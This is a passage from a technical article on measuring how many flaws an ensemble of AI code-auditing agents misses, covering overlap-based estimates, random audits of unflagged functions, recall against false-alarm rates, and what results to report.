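The estimate depends on matching findings correctly. If the team failed to match 4 of the 16 flaws that A and B both found, it would count 16 flaws found only by A, 12 found only by B and 12 found by both. The estimated minimum would rise from 6 missed flaws to 16. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in wildlife research, where a mistake in reading an animal's DNA creates a "ghost" animal that researchers never catch again.

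Kim and colleagues treat two reports as the same flaw if one minimal fix would stop both attacks. On 48 reports of ten known flaws, their method recognised all the duplicates, whereas grouping by the sequence of function calls before the crash would have counted them as 20 separate flaws.

Chang and Zhang advise having agents nominate items separately, checking every item that at least one agent nominates, and recording which agents found each threat. If reviewers see only items with two or more votes, they cannot learn which single votes were right. A cascade that stops at the first flag also leaves that record incomplete, because later agents never examine the flagged item. A team can still run every agent on a random sample and have people check all the flags.

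The estimate can be wrong without any sign that its assumptions have failed. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the overlap between logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. Two of the logs lost records during the same outages, and the 95% confidence interval based on these two contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which the outages did not affect, the interval from a similar method contained the true number in 269 runs.

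Two runs of one model tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, so comparing them reveals few of the misses. Comparing the model with a different kind of tool, such as one that tries random inputs until the program crashes, may reveal more. But if the two tools specialise in different kinds of flaw, the team has to compare them within one kind at a time.

### Audit the unflagged items

To estimate recall without making assumptions about the agents, people must review unflagged items. In an *audit*, reviewers examine a random sample of these items as carefully as they examine flagged ones. If they examine 300 of the 900 unflagged functions and find 2 vulnerable ones, the estimate for all 900 is 6. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 18, so recall is between 67% and 95%.

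The required sample does not grow with the number of agents. In the conference example, auditing 192 of the 800 papers that no reviewer nominated would estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. If the AI reviewers missed 150 or more, the audit would find at least 36 of them on average. Finding far fewer would suggest that the assumption behind the 44% limit was wrong.

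The conference could instead add a fourth AI reviewer. If all four are interchangeable, the fourth will find, on average, no more new papers than each of the first three found that the other two missed, which is 90 / 3 = 30. This limit does not apply to a different kind of agent. The audit would use almost all of a budget of 200 more expert reviews, while the fourth reviewer would need expert reviews only for its new nominations. The audit is the better choice if the conference wants to know its recall, and it may also find more papers.

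An audit is much harder when vulnerable functions are rare. An estimate that could be off by 50 in 1,000 functions is useless if only 10 are vulnerable. If reviewers find no vulnerabilities in a random sample of *n* unflagged functions, up to about 3/*n* of all unflagged functions could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 300, that limit is about 1%, or 100 vulnerable functions in a program with 10,000 unflagged ones.

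The team can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling risky code more heavily. For example, it could review half of the functions that handle outside input and one in ten of the rest. Each flaw found in the first group would then count as 2 in the estimate, and each flaw found in the second group as 10.

The audit also misses any flaw the reviewers overlook. A team could include functions with known flaws from past fixes, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many of the flaws they find.

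### Recall depends on how much the ensemble flags

Even an accurate estimate of recall is of little use without the false-alarm rate. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both on short Python functions written by a language model, of which 110 were defective and 150 passed all their tests. The defects were ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. The main auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each function eight times and graded each problem it found as either "blocker" or "advisory". The system flagged a function if the auditor reported a blocker in any of the eight readings.

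| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 6.2 |
| Eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 14.0 |
| Twenty readings from three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 12.2 |
| Eight readings with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 24.2 |

Eight readings found almost three times as many defects as one reading did. But if only 1% of functions were defective, the seven extra readings would add about 59 false alarms for each extra defect found.

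Adding twelve readings by two other models raised recall from 30.0% to 48.2%, but adding random flags until the false-alarm rate reached the same 36.0% would have raised it to about 47%. The added instruction to look for problems that the visible tests did not cover was far more useful. It raised the auditor's recall to 60.9% at nearly the same false-alarm rate as the three models together.

Dong also compared two rules for how serious a finding must be to count.

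| Eight readings | Blockers only | Any finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% recall, 16.0% false alarms | 34.5% recall, 19.3% false alarms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% recall, 3.3% false alarms | 59.1% recall, 34.0% false alarms |

Terra looks much better than Sonnet when only blockers count, but worse when any finding counts. Sonnet reported many problems but rarely called them blockers. Dong chose the blockers-only rule in advance and treats the any-finding rule as exploratory. Under the any-finding rule, both models have almost the same ratio of recall to false-alarm rate, so their flags would be about equally precise on the same code, but Sonnet would find more defects.

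Whether the defects were planted or occurred naturally made an even larger difference. Terra flagged 90 of the 92 functions with planted defects, but only 33 of the 110 with natural ones. High recall on planted defects, which OpenAI included in its test of Aardvark, is therefore weak evidence of high recall on natural ones.

### What to report

A report on an ensemble should contain enough information for another team to work out what the ensemble would do on its own code:

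- Recall and the false-alarm rate, each with a confidence interval and the number of items behind it. Dong's main result is a recall of 30.0% (20.0–40.7%) at a false-alarm rate of 16.0% (10.1–22.3%). If recall comes from everyday use, the report should give a range and explain whether it rests on an audit or on an assumption about the agents.
- The base rate in the test and the one expected in use, with the precision at each. The report should also explain where the threats came from and how people confirmed them.
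- Both error rates for each agent alone, so that readers can compare the ensemble with its best member.
- The exact voting rule, including any weights, the severity needed for a flag and the treatment of missing verdicts. Readers also need to know whether the team chose the rule before seeing the results, and on which items.
- Which agents flagged each confirmed threat and each false alarm, and how the team matched duplicate findings. With these records, another team can test a different vote threshold, remove an agent or estimate the misses without running the models again.
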